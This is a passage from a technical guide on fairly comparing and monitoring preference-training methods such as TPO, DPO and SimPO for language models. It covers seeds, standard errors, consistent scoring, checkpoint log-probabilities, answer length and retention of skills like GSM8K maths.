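With 10,000 prompts in batches of 32, one pass of SFT followed by one pass of DPO updates the model about 625 times, while one pass of TPO updates it about 313 times. A fair test would run TPO for one pass and for two, and report the number of steps and the computing time.

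Each method needs the same number of attempts at finding good settings, including those for the SFT stage. Geng and colleagues did this when they replaced DPO with SimPO in their experiment with weak data. They kept the data and starting model fixed and tried two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four combinations of SimPO's constants. SimPO averaged 62.4 over 11 benchmarks and DPO 63.4, compared with 57.2 before training. A single benchmark would have been misleading, because SimPO was 7.7 points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 but 1.6 points ahead on a coding test. Researchers should choose settings on separate validation questions, since picking the best of 32 runs on the final test favours whichever method had the luckiest run.

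**Seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Running each method with five seeds would show how much its scores vary when nothing else changes. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The six trained models would need 30 runs, plus those for tuning. That is feasible with a small model, such as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the example command in *TPO Trainer*, but the results would still need confirming on a larger one.

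Comparing models question by question reduces the noise from a small set of test questions, which more seeds don't remove. Suppose two models solve 52 and 49 per cent of GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Treating the results as independent samples gives the 3-point difference a standard error of 1.9 points. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20 per cent of the problems, comparing them question by question reduces the standard error to 1.2 points, which makes the same difference much more convincing.

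**Scoring.** Every model should be scored with the same script and prompt template. In *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, an online discussion of a Llama model, users compare scores of 84.5 and 76.95 on that test, and one suspects that the prompt style explains the difference. That 7.5-point gap is larger than TPO's lead over DPO with 40,000 examples, so scores from different papers can't show whether triples beat pairs.

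### Checking the preferred response against the start

A developer who trains on triples or pairs also needs to know whether a particular run is improving the model. The usual training metrics can look good while the model gets worse.

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, had a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters act as a customer-service agent, calling software tools to change bookings or orders for simulated customers. For tasks that the model solved only some of the time, he found the point at which a successful and a failed attempt took different actions. He used the action from the successful attempt as the preferred response and the action from the failed attempt as the rejected one, which gave 161 pairs.

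Tang trained the model on them with 16 DPO configurations, three of which are shown here. The reward is the implicit score without the factor $\beta$, and the margin and accuracy are defined as in TRL's logs.

| Training | Reward of the preferred response | Margin | Accuracy | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, $\beta$ = 0.20 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Better in airline, retail and banking |
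| 150 steps, $\beta$ = 0.20 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| 150 steps, $\beta$ = 0.15, higher learning rate | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Lost earlier abilities in airline and retail |

A developer who chose by margin or accuracy would have picked the worst of the three. A reward of −1.16 means the correct action was only about a third as likely as before training. Across the 16 configurations, Tang found that a positive reward on the preferred response was a better guide than margin or accuracy.

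The best configuration raised the average score over 375 tasks modestly, from 0.338 to 0.355. Tang tested only one model, evaluated it on the tasks that had supplied the pairs and reported no error bars. Zero is also not a universal threshold, because a model fine-tuned on its preferred responses tends to make them somewhat less likely during DPO. Tang's preferred actions were ones that the model had already taken successfully, so any fall meant that it became less likely to repeat a correct action.

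TPO has no frozen model to compare with, so the developer has to record the starting point. A simple method is to set aside 200 triples, compute the log-probability of each response before training, and repeat the calculation at every checkpoint. Dividing by length keeps a few long responses from dominating the average. The changes since the start show these patterns:

| Gold | Preferred | Rejected | Likely explanation |
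|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up or level | Down | Training works as intended |
| Up | Up | Up by as much | The model learns what the responses share, such as their format, and the preference term is too weak |
| Up | Down | Down further | The comparison also pushes down the preferred response, which is harmless if sampled answers are still good |
| Down | Down | Down further | Probability moves to text that no judge has scored, so the learning rate is too high or the imitation term too weak |

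In the last case, the developer should read some fresh answers before changing any settings, because the numbers don't show where the probability went.

### Checking answer length

Preference training often makes answers longer without improving them, and judges may reward the extra length. Saeidi and colleagues found that TPO mostly avoids this problem, and its answers to the Arena-Hard prompts were among the three shortest in every setting.

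Models trained with TPO-L wrote even shorter answers, except with 5,000 triples. Raising TPO-L's margin made the answers longer again, so averaging the log-probability over length doesn't control verbosity by itself.

Answer length can distort comparisons between methods. *RePO* (2025), a paper on another preference loss, reports that CPO's answers tend to be about 50 per cent longer and that Arena-Hard doesn't penalise length. Longer answers may explain part of CPO's Arena-Hard score of 9.3 with 40,000 examples, the highest among TPO's rivals.

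A developer can compare the lengths of the trained model's answers with those of the starting model and the gold responses, on the same prompts. These are three common failures:

- Answers grow by half and the ordinary win rate rises, but the length-corrected rate doesn't. The model has learned to pad.
- Many answers reach the token limit. The model repeats itself or no longer knows when to stop.
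- Answers shrink to a sentence or two. The preferred responses in the data may be shorter than the rejected ones, or broken-off texts may have won comparisons.

Average answer length can look normal even when a few answers run to the token limit, because many short ones offset them. The share of answers that hit the limit is a better measure.

### Checking skills outside the training data

UltraFeedback consists mainly of general requests, so a model can improve on them while losing ability elsewhere. Saeidi and colleagues track this with the change in average accuracy over five tests, measured from the SFT model. The comparison should start from the model before any fine-tuning. With 5,000 examples, DPO raised Llama's six-test average by 1.3 points over the SFT model but left it 4.1 points below the model before fine-tuning.

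*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) plots preference scores on the horizontal axis and general language ability on the vertical axis. A good run moves to the right and falls as little as possible. Plotting every checkpoint shows when further training starts to reduce ability more than it raises preference scores.

The tests have to cover several skills. After DPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 67.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which was slightly more than before. But its score on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, fell from 68.7 to 54.5. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop. A model can lose the ability to write out a solution in many steps while still recognising the right option in a list.

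A low GSM8K score can also come from a formatting failure. In *GSM8K failure with Llama 3 finetunes*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, a user reports many such failures among fine-tuned Llama 3 models and suspects altered tokenizer settings. To check for this, a developer can score the same answers twice, once accepting only the required answer format and once accepting the last number in the text. If the lenient score is much higher, the model can still do the arithmetic, and the developer should repair the template or the stop token before retraining. If both scores are low, the solutions are wrong.
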